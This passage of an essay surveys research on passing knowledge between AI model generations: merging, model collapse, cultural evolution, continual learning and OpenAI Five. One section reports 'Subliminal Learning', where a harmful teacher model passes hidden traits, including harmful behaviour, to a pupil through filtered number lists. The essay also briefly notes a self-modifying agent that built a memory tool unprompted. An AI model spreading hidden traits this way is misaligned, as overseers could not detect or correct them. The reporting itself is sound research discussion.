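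The simplest method is to average the weights. Suppose *n* copies start from the same weights *w*, and learning their jobs changes those weights by *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *dₙ*. The merged model is then *w* + (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₙ*)/*n*. If the jobs have little in common, each copy's change shrinks to 1/*n* of its size. If one of a thousand copies learned nursing, the thousandth of its change that remains may have no effect at all. Adding the changes instead of averaging them keeps each at full size, but then they can interfere with one another. If one copy works in an office that writes the day first in dates and another in an office that writes the month first, no average of the two habits is right in both offices. The merged model needs to learn which rule applies where, which neither copy had any reason to learn.

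Merging is easier when the copies are all learning the same thing. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained eight copies of a language model on different portions of web text. The copies worked separately for hundreds of steps at a time before sharing their changes. They did as well as copies trained the ordinary way, which share after every step, while communicating 500 times less. This supports Hinton's claim about pooling and shows that the copies needn't communicate constantly. But all eight were learning to predict the same kind of text, and they still merged regularly.

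*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), by Yadav, Vu and colleagues, comes closer to Patel's proposal. They trained copies of a model on different language tasks, then merged up to eight of the copies. The models had between 1 billion and 64 billion weights. Merging worked better with larger models and with models that had already learned to follow instructions. When the researchers merged eight large models, the result often did better on new tasks than a single model trained on all the original tasks together.

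The advantage of size is encouraging for Patel, since today's leading models are probably larger still. But eight models that each learned a short, well-defined task are very different from thousands of workers with months of experience at different jobs. Those workers' experience would also include mistakes, private information and lessons that apply to only one employer.

A company could avoid averaging by collecting records of what its copies did and training the next model on them. This is slower because the new model has to learn from the records, but the records include dates from both offices, so the model can learn when to use each format. The company could also remove bad lessons before training. The training time would depend on how much practice the next model needed to learn from each record.

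### What copies get wrong together

A thousand copies of one researcher may be less useful than a thousand different researchers. Suppose each of a thousand people independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem. At least one of them will almost certainly succeed. If a thousand copies each have the same 1% chance but all fail for the same reason, the group's chance is still only 1%.

Real copies fall somewhere in between. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two copies can try different approaches. Their owner can also give them different instructions. Karnofsky expects digital people to gain from comparing copies that have had different experiences. But none of this helps if the copies need an idea they didn't learn in their shared training.

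Even separately trained models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one widely used set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. One likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same text. Exact copies share all their training text and their weights, so their errors should be at least as similar.

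Mistakes can also build up when each model learns from the last one's text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this model collapse. It happens partly because samples tend to miss rare cases. Suppose someone estimates how much people's heights vary from a sample of 100, invents 100 new people to match the estimate, and then repeats the process with the invented people. Each sample usually misses some of the very tall and very short, so its variance is on average 1% smaller than that of the population it came from. After 100 rounds, the average variance would be 37% of its starting value.

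The researchers tested this on a small language model with 125 million weights. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next generation on that text, and repeated the process. When they gave an early generation the start of a passage on medieval architecture, it continued with text about buildings. The ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In another version, each generation kept a random 10% of the original articles in its training text, and the damage was much smaller.

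In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the original experiment was unrealistic because each generation's data replaced the previous generation's, whereas developers keep old text and add to it. The researchers compared the two approaches mathematically in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. When new data replaces the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large as at first. The error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's if new data is added to the old instead. They found the same pattern in experiments with small models of language, images and molecules.

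Keeping the original data prevents runaway decline in these cases, but to improve by learning from their own text, models also need some way of telling good text from bad. DeepSeek had R1 attempt each reasoning problem several times and kept only the correct solutions to train other models. This works well for mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to do for an essay or a new scientific theory.

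Checking the text may still miss some of what a pupil learns from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed every response that didn't fit a strict format and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the lists contained no reference to owls.

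The team then used a teacher that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure computer code. They had it write numbers and removed any with bad associations, such as 666. A pupil trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary open-ended questions about 10% of the time, while models trained on a normal teacher's numbers almost never did.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and pupil came from different base models. The researchers also proved a result that helps explain why. If the two networks start from the same weights, the pupil can take one small enough step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any input, without moving further from the teacher on the task the teacher was trained on. The step will generally move it closer. This is a stranger version of what happened with the 7s and 8s, where the pupil learned about digits it never saw.

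A developer can reduce this risk by choosing a teacher and a pupil from different model families. But a company that builds each model on the last one's weights doesn't have that option, and its new model starts with whatever hidden traits the old one had.

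## How knowledge accumulates over generations

A toy model with made-up numbers can show how passing on knowledge and adding to it together produce progress.

### A toy model

Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *f* of what the last one knew and adds *d* units of its own. If one generation knows *K* units, the next knows *fK* + *d*. Growth stops when losses equal additions, which happens at *K* = *d*/(1 − *f*). The table starts from no knowledge and sets *d* to 1.

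| Fraction kept | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |

Keeping 99% of knowledge each generation instead of 90% raises the ceiling on knowledge tenfold, and perfect transmission removes it. But the differences are small at first. After ten generations, a society that keeps 90% has about two-thirds of the knowledge it will ever have, while one that keeps 99% has less than a tenth. A ten-generation experiment could easily miss the ceiling.

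*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses a similar rule to model creatures that inherit what their parents learned. In each generation, learning and transmission together move behaviour a fixed fraction of the way towards what best suits the environment. Better transmission gets the population to that optimum sooner but cannot take it further. The model fits a skill such as finding the shortest route, but it fits science poorly because science has no obvious best state to reach.

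The amount each generation discovers may also grow with what it already knows, because old discoveries help people make new ones. If a generation with knowledge *K* passes on a fraction *f* of it and adds *gK*, the next one knows (*f* + *g*)*K*, so knowledge grows only if *f* + *g* is more than 1. If *g* is 0.05, raising *f* from 0.94 to 0.96 turns a decline of 1% per generation into growth of 1%, and that growth has no limit.

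However, discoveries may get harder as the easy ones run out. Suppose each generation perfectly copies the *K* units of knowledge it inherits, but adds only 1/*K* units. Starting from 1 unit, it takes about 100 generations to reach 14 units and about 400 to reach 28. Growth never stops, but each doubling takes about four times as long as the last.

An exact copy of a machine has *f* = 1, but if it learns nothing after release, it also has *d* = 0. Generation length also matters. A line of machines with a new generation every year would go through 20 generations while a person grows up, so it could add much less knowledge in each one and still progress faster than people.

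### Why human progress sped up

Human history looks like the best example of inherited knowledge causing a sudden advance. Some AI theorists expect AI to make a similar jump, which they call a sharp left turn. They compare evolution to the process that trains a model, and a brain to the model itself. Brains learned far faster than evolution could change them, so a trained model might also start gaining abilities far faster than its training had supplied them.

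In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) accepts that human progress jumped but argues that the cause doesn't apply to AI. On his account, nearly everything other animals learn is lost when they die. The next generation inherits only genes, slightly changed by natural selection. Humans got around this bottleneck by passing on some of their learning through culture.

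Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which he considers conservative. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

The calculation assumes that one brain update is worth at least one generation of natural selection, and the figure of one part in 10,000 is a guess. Also, most of what people learn in their first 20 years is already known to others. In the toy model, that learning keeps *f* high but adds nothing to *d*. But even if only one update in a million produced something new and lasting, culture would still be about 1,200 times as fast as natural selection.

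Pope thinks AI training has no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. Developers put most of their computation into one large training run instead of training millions of small models and deleting them. He doubts that OpenAI used as much computation in total to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used for the final run.

He concedes that developers train each new model from scratch, but says that reusing the old computation would gain them fairly little, because each leading model uses so much more than the last. If each model uses *r* times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together used 1/(*r* − 1) times as much as the newest. That is 11% when *r* = 10 and 100% when *r* = 2, so inheritance becomes more valuable if growth in computation slows. Even then, the gain is far less than a factor of a billion.

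Pope still thinks progress could become very fast in two ways. AI systems could do AI research, and progress would speed up sharply around the time they contributed more than people did. They could also seek out training data that gives them useful new abilities. For example, an AI trying to get better at bioengineering might gather and analyse biological data much faster than human scientists do. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

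Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that Pope's account of evolution was somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals already passed things on without genes. The young imitate their parents, receive hormonal signals from them, and grow up in surroundings changed by earlier generations, such as the pond behind a beaver dam. In some parts of a monkey's brain, about 10% of the cells respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which suggests a great capacity for imitation. Such channels have evolved many times, so Kulveit finds it surprising that an enormous gain from using them more would have gone unused.

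He suggests that culture may have been a new kind of evolution, in which practices were copied from brain to brain. Once a practice gained more people than it lost, a second evolutionary search began and found things like fire, language and trade. This resembles the point in the toy model where *f* + *g* passes 1, since a small change there has very large effects.

Kulveit also imagines a world where repeating a particular string of 128 bits lets a person cast a powerful spell. People could easily teach the string to their children, but nobody knows it yet, and everything changes when someone stumbles on it. If human culture started in a similar way, machines might make a similar discovery, and showing that AI training wastes little computation wouldn't rule out a sudden jump. Kulveit doesn't claim to know that this happened. He thinks we don't understand the cause well enough to draw Pope's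 conclusion, and he is also sceptical of some strong conclusions others draw from human evolution.

He disputes the claim about AI as well. GPT-4 loses what a user has taught it when a new chat begins, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. By the earlier estimate, a million copies running for a year perform about six times as much computation as their training took. Computation doesn't directly measure learning, so this ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the untapped learning is well worth having, though tiny compared with what Pope finds in evolution.

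### Whether animal cultures had stopped growing

Pope's strongest answer to Kulveit is that the older ways of passing information between generations were already carrying all they could. They gave each generation a fixed advantage over genes alone. Human culture could carry more and more over time, so what people learned in their lifetimes began to affect the rate of progress as well as its level.

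Research on animal culture supports much of this. *The transition from animal to human culture* reports that animal traditions may spread and persist but generally don't improve or grow more complex. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports that bees can learn from others what they couldn't work out for themselves. However, nobody has seen them build a technology this way.

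Some animals are exceptions, however. According to *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning and recombination*, cranes and hoofed animals reintroduced to areas where their species had died out had largely lost their migration routes. They gradually regained them, and over generations the routes became straighter and better suited to the land. In a comparison described in *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, bighorn sheep from a population established for over 200 years migrated twice as efficiently as those from one established for at most 35 years.

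Japanese macaques have changed their traditions too. In 1953 a young female called Imo began to wash the sand off sweet potatoes in a stream. Within a decade, macaques were also dipping the potatoes in seawater between bites, possibly for the taste. By the 1980s some were digging pools in secluded places so they could wash their food where others wouldn't see it and steal it.

These cases show that animal traditions can improve for decades, so at least some channels were not always full. But they don't show open-ended growth. A migration route can only get so straight, and the older sheep population may already be close to that limit. The macaques' later habits are more varied than Imo's but don't obviously depend on a long series of earlier inventions. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* lists similar claims for crows, baboons, pigeons and chimpanzees, and researchers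 still disagree about whether any of these cases are equivalent to what humans do.

Pope seems broadly right that animal cultures level off. His argument also requires that they level off because their channels couldn't carry any more, which is much less certain. Caldwell (2018), in *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture*, writes that it remains unclear how human transmission supports accumulation and why other species show so little of it. In the toy model, a small *d* can produce a low ceiling as easily as a small *f* can.

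Early stone tools suggest that passing knowledge on reliably wasn't enough to make it accumulate. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* dates the oldest known tools to about 3.3 million years ago and the first Oldowan tools, a simple style made by striking flakes from a stone, to about 2.9 million years ago. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) checked the dates of Oldowan sites in Africa and found no gap long enough to suggest that people had lost the knowledge. Yet *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people began making tools too difficult to learn to make just by watching.

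If both datings are right, toolmaking survived for about two million years before anyone built much on it. That is around 100,000 generations with a high *f* and almost no *d*. The record doesn't prove continuous teaching, because groups might have forgotten the craft and reinvented it too quickly to leave a gap. Still, the record fits Kulveit's view better than Pope's, because it suggests that toolmakers lacked something other than a way to pass on skills.

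Even the growth of human technology is harder to measure than it seems. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that some of the evidence usually cited for ever-increasing complexity doesn't show it. One study, for instance, counted outstanding contributions to academic fields, which doesn't measure how complex they were.

Kulveit therefore has the stronger argument about history, since the cause of the human jump is still unknown. This also removes one reason to expect machines to jump, because nobody knows whether they have whatever people acquired.

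### Passing on knowledge in writing

Experimenters can control what one generation leaves to the next. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), 80 people in ten chains of eight played ten simple video games without being told the rules. Each player had two lives per game, then wrote a message for the next player, who could edit it before passing it on. Players earned a bonus for their own performance and for their successor's.

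The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and the number rose by about 1.5 with each generation. The typical message grew from two sentences to six. Sometimes a player failed the first level right after someone else had beaten the whole game, but the message usually survived, and the next player could recover.

Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people from an earlier experiment who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average lone player, in about the same number of lives. Games that lone players learned slowly also took the chains a long time, and the correlation between the two sets of learning curves was 0.87. The written messages therefore made up for almost everything lost when one player replaced another. But the chains did no better than one person who could keep playing.

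In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with machines. Their agent kept several possible rulebooks for each game, tested them against what it saw, and used a language model to write and interpret advice. Ten generations of agents had two lives each. Performance rose over the generations in all eight games that the first agents hadn't already mastered.

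In two of those games, later agents sometimes did worse than earlier ones. One game had two good strategies, but a message could describe only one, which discouraged successors from trying the other. False advice did similar harm. When a message described some harmless green blocks as dangerous, both a person and an agent avoided them for the first three attempts. Much of the agents' success also came from the language the researchers gave them for writing rules, which fitted these games exactly. A language model playing on its own usually completed no levels, even with many lives.

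Newer language models can play such games without this help. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) measured how much they lose when they pass on notes instead of remembering past games. Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one, the player has to work out that certain lamps show how to set two dials before pressing a button. One agent played eight lives and remembered everything. A chain of eight agents played one life each and left notes of up to 300 characters, enough to state all the rules of any one world.

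All six models that Yibo Liu tested learned less in the chain than as a lone agent. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the lone agent had after four lives. For the other two, it did worse. The chains lost between 19% and 48% of what the lone agents gained from experience, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, lost the smallest share.

Facts already in a note were much more likely to be kept in the next one than missing facts were to be added. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was right in one note was also right in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next only 14% of the time. At these rates, losses and gains balance when a note contains about 56% of the facts. The real notes levelled off at about 50% by the fifth life, close to what this version of the toy model predicts.

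The missing facts were often ones that no agent could work out from a single life. An agent might see a clue, not recognise it, and not pass it on. A later agent who saw the other clue needed to work out the fact would then be missing the first.

Yibo Liu tested this explanation by changing what the agents could read. When each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives, it did about as well as an agent that had lived through them. In another version, agents still played from a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the full record. On the worlds where each model had lost the most, this change recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 40% for a weaker model. Telling the writers to revise the old note or to list what they had confirmed made little difference.

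This is good evidence that machines can pass on knowledge cheaply, an advantage they have over people. People can't leave a complete record of their lives, and a successor would need a lifetime to read one. A machine's owner can store everything it saw and did for very little money. But the lives in Liu's study lasted at most 60 moves, and years of work would produce far more text than current models can read at once.

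It isn't clear why Liu's chains fell behind when Tessler and colleagues' chains didn't. People may be better at deciding what to write down. But Liu's agents faced a new layout in every life, so passing on a route was useless, and many of the worlds' rules took more than one life to discover.

Other experiments suggest that machines need records they can build on. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents in a simulated world can make lasting artifacts. The artifacts formed long lines of descent only when agents repeatedly reused and extended earlier ones. When agents could only send each other messages, the lines stayed short and broken. In *Hyperagents* (2026), an agent that could modify itself wrote its own tool for storing lessons, although nobody had told it to. It used one success from generation 55 and one failure from generation 66 to improve generation 67.

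Copying skills directly could make people neglect shared records. In *Time Without Death*, Canhui Liu (2026) simulated two populations of learning agents. In one, each dying agent's skill was copied to its successor. In the other, the skill was lost, and successors had only what earlier agents had put in a shared store. Individuals in the two populations ended up about equally able, scoring 0.93 and 0.92. But newcomers who could use only the store scored 0.93 if it came from the population that lost skills and 0.50, no better than chance, if it came from the population that copied them.

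Canhui Liu built part of this result into the simulation, since the copied agents had no reason to write anything down and didn't. When agents could choose whether to spend resources on writing, the habit barely evolved, even in the population that lost its skills. The simulation still points to a real danger for a developer who relies on copying weights, because a successor that can't use those weights will need written records, and there may be none.

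### Balancing imitation and discovery

A learner that can easily imitate others may stop looking for anything new. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) notes that if discovery takes a lot of time or effort, imitators can outcompete innovators, leaving less worth imitating. It adds that copying alone can't produce anything not already in the behaviour a learner sees. In the toy model, a rise in *f* might then come with a fall in *d*.

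Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, studied this balance in reinforcement learning. They used three tasks:

- In Memory Sequence, an agent guesses a hidden series of digits one at a time.
- In Goal Sequence, it moves around a 7-by-7 grid and has to find goals in the right order, but it sees only the nine cells in front of it.
- In the third task, a version of the travelling salesperson problem, it looks for a short route through cities whose positions it may not be able to see.

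Each new agent could watch an agent from the previous generation at work. The older agent was always visible at first, then appeared less and less often until the learner was on its own. The learner was rewarded only for doing the task, so it could decide how much to imitate.

In one set of experiments, the agents' weights stayed fixed after an initial training, and each generation learned only by remembering what happened during a few trials. The researchers prepared these agents by letting them watch an expert that made mistakes, and varied its error rate. Agents relied too much on an expert that was too accurate and explored too little, while those that watched a too erratic expert never learned to make use of others. In Memory Sequence, the best-prepared agents beat both the experts they had watched and agents that learned alone over a single long lifetime. Goal Sequence required a more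 accurate but still imperfect expert, probably because following another agent around a grid is hard to learn.

In another set of experiments, each generation was a new network trained from random weights. The researchers compared this chain of generations with a single network trained for as long as several generations combined. In Memory Sequence, one round of learning from predecessors was enough to beat a single network trained for five generations' worth of time. In Goal Sequence, the chain overtook a single network trained for as long as four rounds. On the travelling salesperson problem, the chain needed two generations to pass a single network trained for as long as five, but later generations improved much less.

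These tasks are small, and a few generations can't show whether improvement would continue. Still, networks that learned from predecessors did better than networks that trained for longer, an advantage that people in the video-game study didn't show. Cook and colleagues think the longer-trained networks settled too early on what they first learned. A new network doesn't have those habits, and it can watch its predecessor to avoid starting from nothing.

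To test this, the researchers randomised the last two layers of a long-lived network from time to time, and the network improved. It did best when it could also watch the previous generation, a combination that amounts to keeping most of what it had learned and relearning the rest.

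## Whether a machine that inherits knowledge can go on learning

The second premise of the argument from skipped childhoods is that a successor can start with a great deal of knowledge and still learn more. A network fails at this if it loses old knowledge whenever it learns something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It also fails if it loses so much plasticity, or ability to learn, that further training has little effect. Cook and colleagues improved a long-lived network by erasing part of it, which is evidence that old weights can interfere with new learning.

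### How a network forgets

All of a network's skills share the same weights. When a developer trains it on a new example, the training procedure changes whichever weights will reduce the error on that example. It does not measure the error on old examples that are no longer in the training data.

Even a network with only two weights can lose an old answer when it learns a new one. The network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose both weights are 1, so it correctly answers 2 when both inputs are 1. It must now learn to answer 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Only the first weight affects this answer, so training lowers that weight to 0. The new answer is right, but when both inputs are 1 the network now answers 1 instead of 2. Weights of 0 and 2 would have worked in both cases, but training on the new example alone left the second weight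 unchanged.

Mixing old examples in with the new ones prevents this, and a machine's owner can store every example. But each update then takes more training than the last. If each year brings one unit of new data and the owner retrains on everything so far, ten years of updates take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of training, compared with 10 for training once on each year's new data. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers with a lot of new data usually accept the extra training and train a new network from scratch.

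Newer methods can reduce forgetting without retraining on all the old data. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a language model with a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any one input. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts activated much more than ordinary text did. Its score on a set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they taught the facts by adjusting all the weights. This is progress, at least for facts, but protecting old knowledge doesn't guarantee that a network can keep learning for years.

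### How a network stops learning

Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs. In a common design, it outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. If its weights drift so far that the total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the network's answer, so training stops adjusting them and the unit stays dormant. Other units may become near-duplicates of each other, and some weights may grow so large that ordinary adjustments have little effect. The network may still do well on what it has already learned, but it has less capacity to learn anything else.

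Forgetting and loss of plasticity can occur separately. A network with frozen weights, for example, can't learn anything new but forgets nothing. Retraining on stored examples protects against forgetting but doesn't reactivate dormant units. Resetting all the weights to random values reactivates them and lets the network learn readily again, but erases everything it had learned.

Dohare and colleagues tested for loss of plasticity with long sequences of tasks. One sequence used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network had to learn to tell apart a new pair of object types, such as cats and houses. Each task had 1,200 training pictures, which the network went through 250 times, and 200 test pictures. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so falling scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning. Networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures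 correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little or no better than a linear network, which can learn only very simple patterns.

Another experiment was closer to what a company would do with a line of models. The researchers trained a network on five kinds of picture, then added five more kinds at a time until it had 100. They kept training it on the old kinds too, so forgetting couldn't explain a decline. At each stage they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same pictures. The old weights helped at first, but after about 40 kinds they became a growing handicap, which a developer who tested only the first few rounds would have missed. With all 100 kinds, the continued network was 5% less accurate than the new one.

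Loss of plasticity can occur even when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues used a standard reinforcement-learning method to teach a simulated ant to walk. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed at every attempt. Larger networks may lose somewhat less plasticity. In a test with scrambled pictures of digits, the smallest networks lost the most, but even those with 10,000 units in each layer lost some.

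The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few of the least useful units. It gives each unit a utility score *u*, which it updates at every step:

*u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × *W*

Here *h* is the unit's current output and *W* is the total size of its outgoing weights, ignoring their signs. A unit that outputs little, or whose output has little effect on other units, gets a low score. The method gives a few low-scoring units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the change doesn't disturb what the network already does. It also protects new units from replacement for a while, since they start with a score of zero. In the experiment with 100 kinds of picture, it replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates.

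This removed the handicap in that experiment and beat the other methods on the ImageNet tasks. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, it also let the ant keep improving until the end of the experiment. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, a 2024 paper by Elsayed and Mahmood, applies a similar idea to both problems. Its method makes small changes to useful units, to protect what they have learned, and larger, partly random changes to the rest.

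A neural network can therefore be trained for a long time without losing plasticity. It is harder to say whether loss of plasticity would seriously limit a line of large language models. Dohare and colleagues couldn't test this, because a systematic study takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training one network. Researchers also haven't agreed on what causes the loss. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites some papers about dormant units and others about curvature, which is how sharply a network's error responds to changes in its weights.

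### Starting from old weights

Even a single round of inheritance can make a network perform worse. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), Ash and Adams trained one network on part of a set of pictures and then on the whole set, and another on the whole set from the start. The second network did better on pictures that neither had seen.

The remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies every old weight by a number λ between 0 and 1, then adds a little random noise. In a simple network with *L* layers, shrinking the weights multiplies every output by λᴸ. With three layers and a λ of 0.5, each output falls to an eighth of its former size. The largest output is still the largest, so the network gives the same answers as before but with less confidence.

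A trained network makes almost no errors on the old pictures, so the new ones cause nearly all the changes in further training. Weakening the network a little first makes it less confident, so the old pictures produce errors again and training has to find weights that suit both sets. Ash and Adams found that this efficiently closed the gap with a new network. A successor treated this way could therefore keep most of what its predecessor knew.

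Dohare and colleagues found that old weights helped in the early rounds, which seems to conflict with Ash and Adams's result. The studies' designs may explain the conflict. Ash and Adams added more pictures of the same kinds, while Dohare and colleagues added new kinds and used several techniques that help a network generalise, such as randomly flipping and cropping the pictures.

### OpenAI Five and its successor

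OpenAI made a much larger comparison with OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. The system was a network with about 159 million weights that learned through self-play, and it beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the developers carried the weights through ten months of changes, including their own changes to the network and the publisher's changes to the game.

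The developers called their method surgery, and used it more than twenty times. In the simplest case, the new network had to choose actions with exactly the same probabilities as the old one in every situation. If it needed an extra piece of information, for instance, the developers could connect the new input with weights of zero, which would leave its behaviour unchanged until training adjusted them. Surgery let the team reuse old weights in a new design that they would not otherwise fit. It also let them switch to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match.

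After the match, OpenAI trained a second network, called Rerun, from random weights, using the final version of the game and the final design throughout. Berner and colleagues report that training Rerun took 150 petaflop/s-days of computation (about 1.3 × 10²² operations), compared with 770 (about 6.7 × 10²²) for OpenAI Five. With a fifth of the computation, Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games, and it was still improving when the team stopped training it.

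The paper says Rerun took two months, but the dates it gives, 18 May and 12 June 2019, are only 25 days apart. Two months seems more likely, because Rerun would have had to average 6 petaflops to finish in 25 days. OpenAI Five averaged only 4.3 over its 180 days of actual training, on hardware that ranged from the same size as Rerun's to about three times as large. Over two months, Rerun would have averaged a more plausible 2.5 petaflops.

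Rerun's fivefold saving in computation can't all be attributed to starting with new weights. OpenAI Five used much of its computation on old versions of the game and on settings that its developers later changed. Rerun avoided this because the developers had already found a design that worked. Most of the saving could come from having that design, but we can't tell from the experiment how much did.

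The stronger evidence against the old weights is that OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached. Both networks had the same design by then, so the design alone doesn't explain the difference. But OpenAI Five had little time to train on the last version of the game. A fairer test would have given it another 150 petaflop/s-days on the final design. Each kind of run was also done only once, so luck may have played a part.

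Inheritance still saved a lot of compute and time while the design was changing. Twenty fresh starts at 150 petaflop/s-days each would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days, about four times what OpenAI Five used. Berner and colleagues estimate that starting again each time would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they concede that the team would probably have made fewer changes under those conditions. For this project, it seems to have been best to keep the old weights while the design was unsettled, then discard them once at the end.

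Rerun also inherited much from OpenAI Five, but not through its weights. Berner and colleagues write that training Rerun would have been impossible without the lessons of the first run, which were built into the code, settings and training environment.

### Childhood and fresh starts

Gopnik describes childhood as a protected period of wide search before efficient action, which suggests another reason for fresh starts. In a 2014 experiment by Lucas, Bridgers, Griffiths and Gopnik, people watched a box that lit up when someone put certain blocks on it. After seeing evidence that lighting the box took two blocks together, four-year-olds applied this rule to new blocks more readily than adults did. The adults tended to go back to assuming that one block was enough. Their assumption was reasonable, since one cause is often enough in everyday life, but it made them slower to learn how this box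 worked. A copied machine could start with many such assumptions and never go through a period without them.

Early experience can also have effects that later experience doesn't undo. Animals have critical periods, early stages when a disturbance does lasting harm. A kitten with one eye covered during such a period may never see normally with that eye, even after the cover comes off. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) looked for a similar effect in neural networks by training them first on blurred pictures, then on clear ones. If the switch came too late, the network never became as accurate as one trained only on clear pictures, even after long further training. Starting with upside-down pictures did no lasting harm, so the effect depended on what was wrong with the early data.

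A network doesn't age as a brain does, so learning alone was enough to limit what it could learn later. A line of models built on the same weights might therefore keep an early weakness through many rounds of training. But blurring every picture is a severe handicap, and a language model's early training is usually much more varied.

Human research fields seem to benefit from fresh starts too. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while researchers who had never worked with the scientist published more. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

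Outsiders may have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a field's leader, or because the leader's allies controlled publication and funding, so the finding isn't evidence that the stars had lost the ability to learn. Many of the newcomers were also established scientists from other fields. They brought a different education, but they hadn't just been through a second childhood. If copies of one model did most of the work in a field, the field might lose this kind of variety, because the model need never die.

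One way for a machine's owner to get these benefits without giving up inheritance is to save a copy at each stage of training. The owner can then return to an early copy, from before the machine acquired a bad habit or lost plasticity, and train it on the later copies' records. An adult can't go back to being five years old with a full record of what happened since. Retraining from a saved copy costs much less than repeating all of pretraining, though the owner has to pay again for the training after that point.

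An owner could also make a hundred copies, randomise a different part of each, and keep whichever learned best. Shrink and perturb is one way to do this, and varying the amount of noise would make some copies search more widely than others. Cook and colleagues' results support this approach on a small scale. It would give the owner something like the wide search of childhood, but all the copies would still have learned from the same text. To get the benefit that Azoulay and colleagues found, the owner would probably need some models trained on different text.

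### Learning after release

Sutskever pictures a superintelligence as a very able 15-year-old who goes out and learns a job, which would require the machine to keep learning after its release. In 2025 Sutton presented a design called OaK, in which every component keeps learning from experience. The design depends on reliable methods for continual learning in deep networks, which researchers do not yet have. Sutton is working on continual learning with Khurram Javed at Oak Lab.

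Most language models instead rely on in-context learning after release. They learn from whatever a user or tool adds to the context window, the text a model can read at one time. Written notes can carry some of what they learn from one session to the next. Because the weights stay fixed, this avoids both problems described above, forgetting and loss of plasticity. It is limited by how much text the model can use and by what the notes leave out.

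ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well a machine can learn in this way. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The games avoid language and specialised knowledge. People can solve all of them, but the leading AI models all scored below 1% at release.

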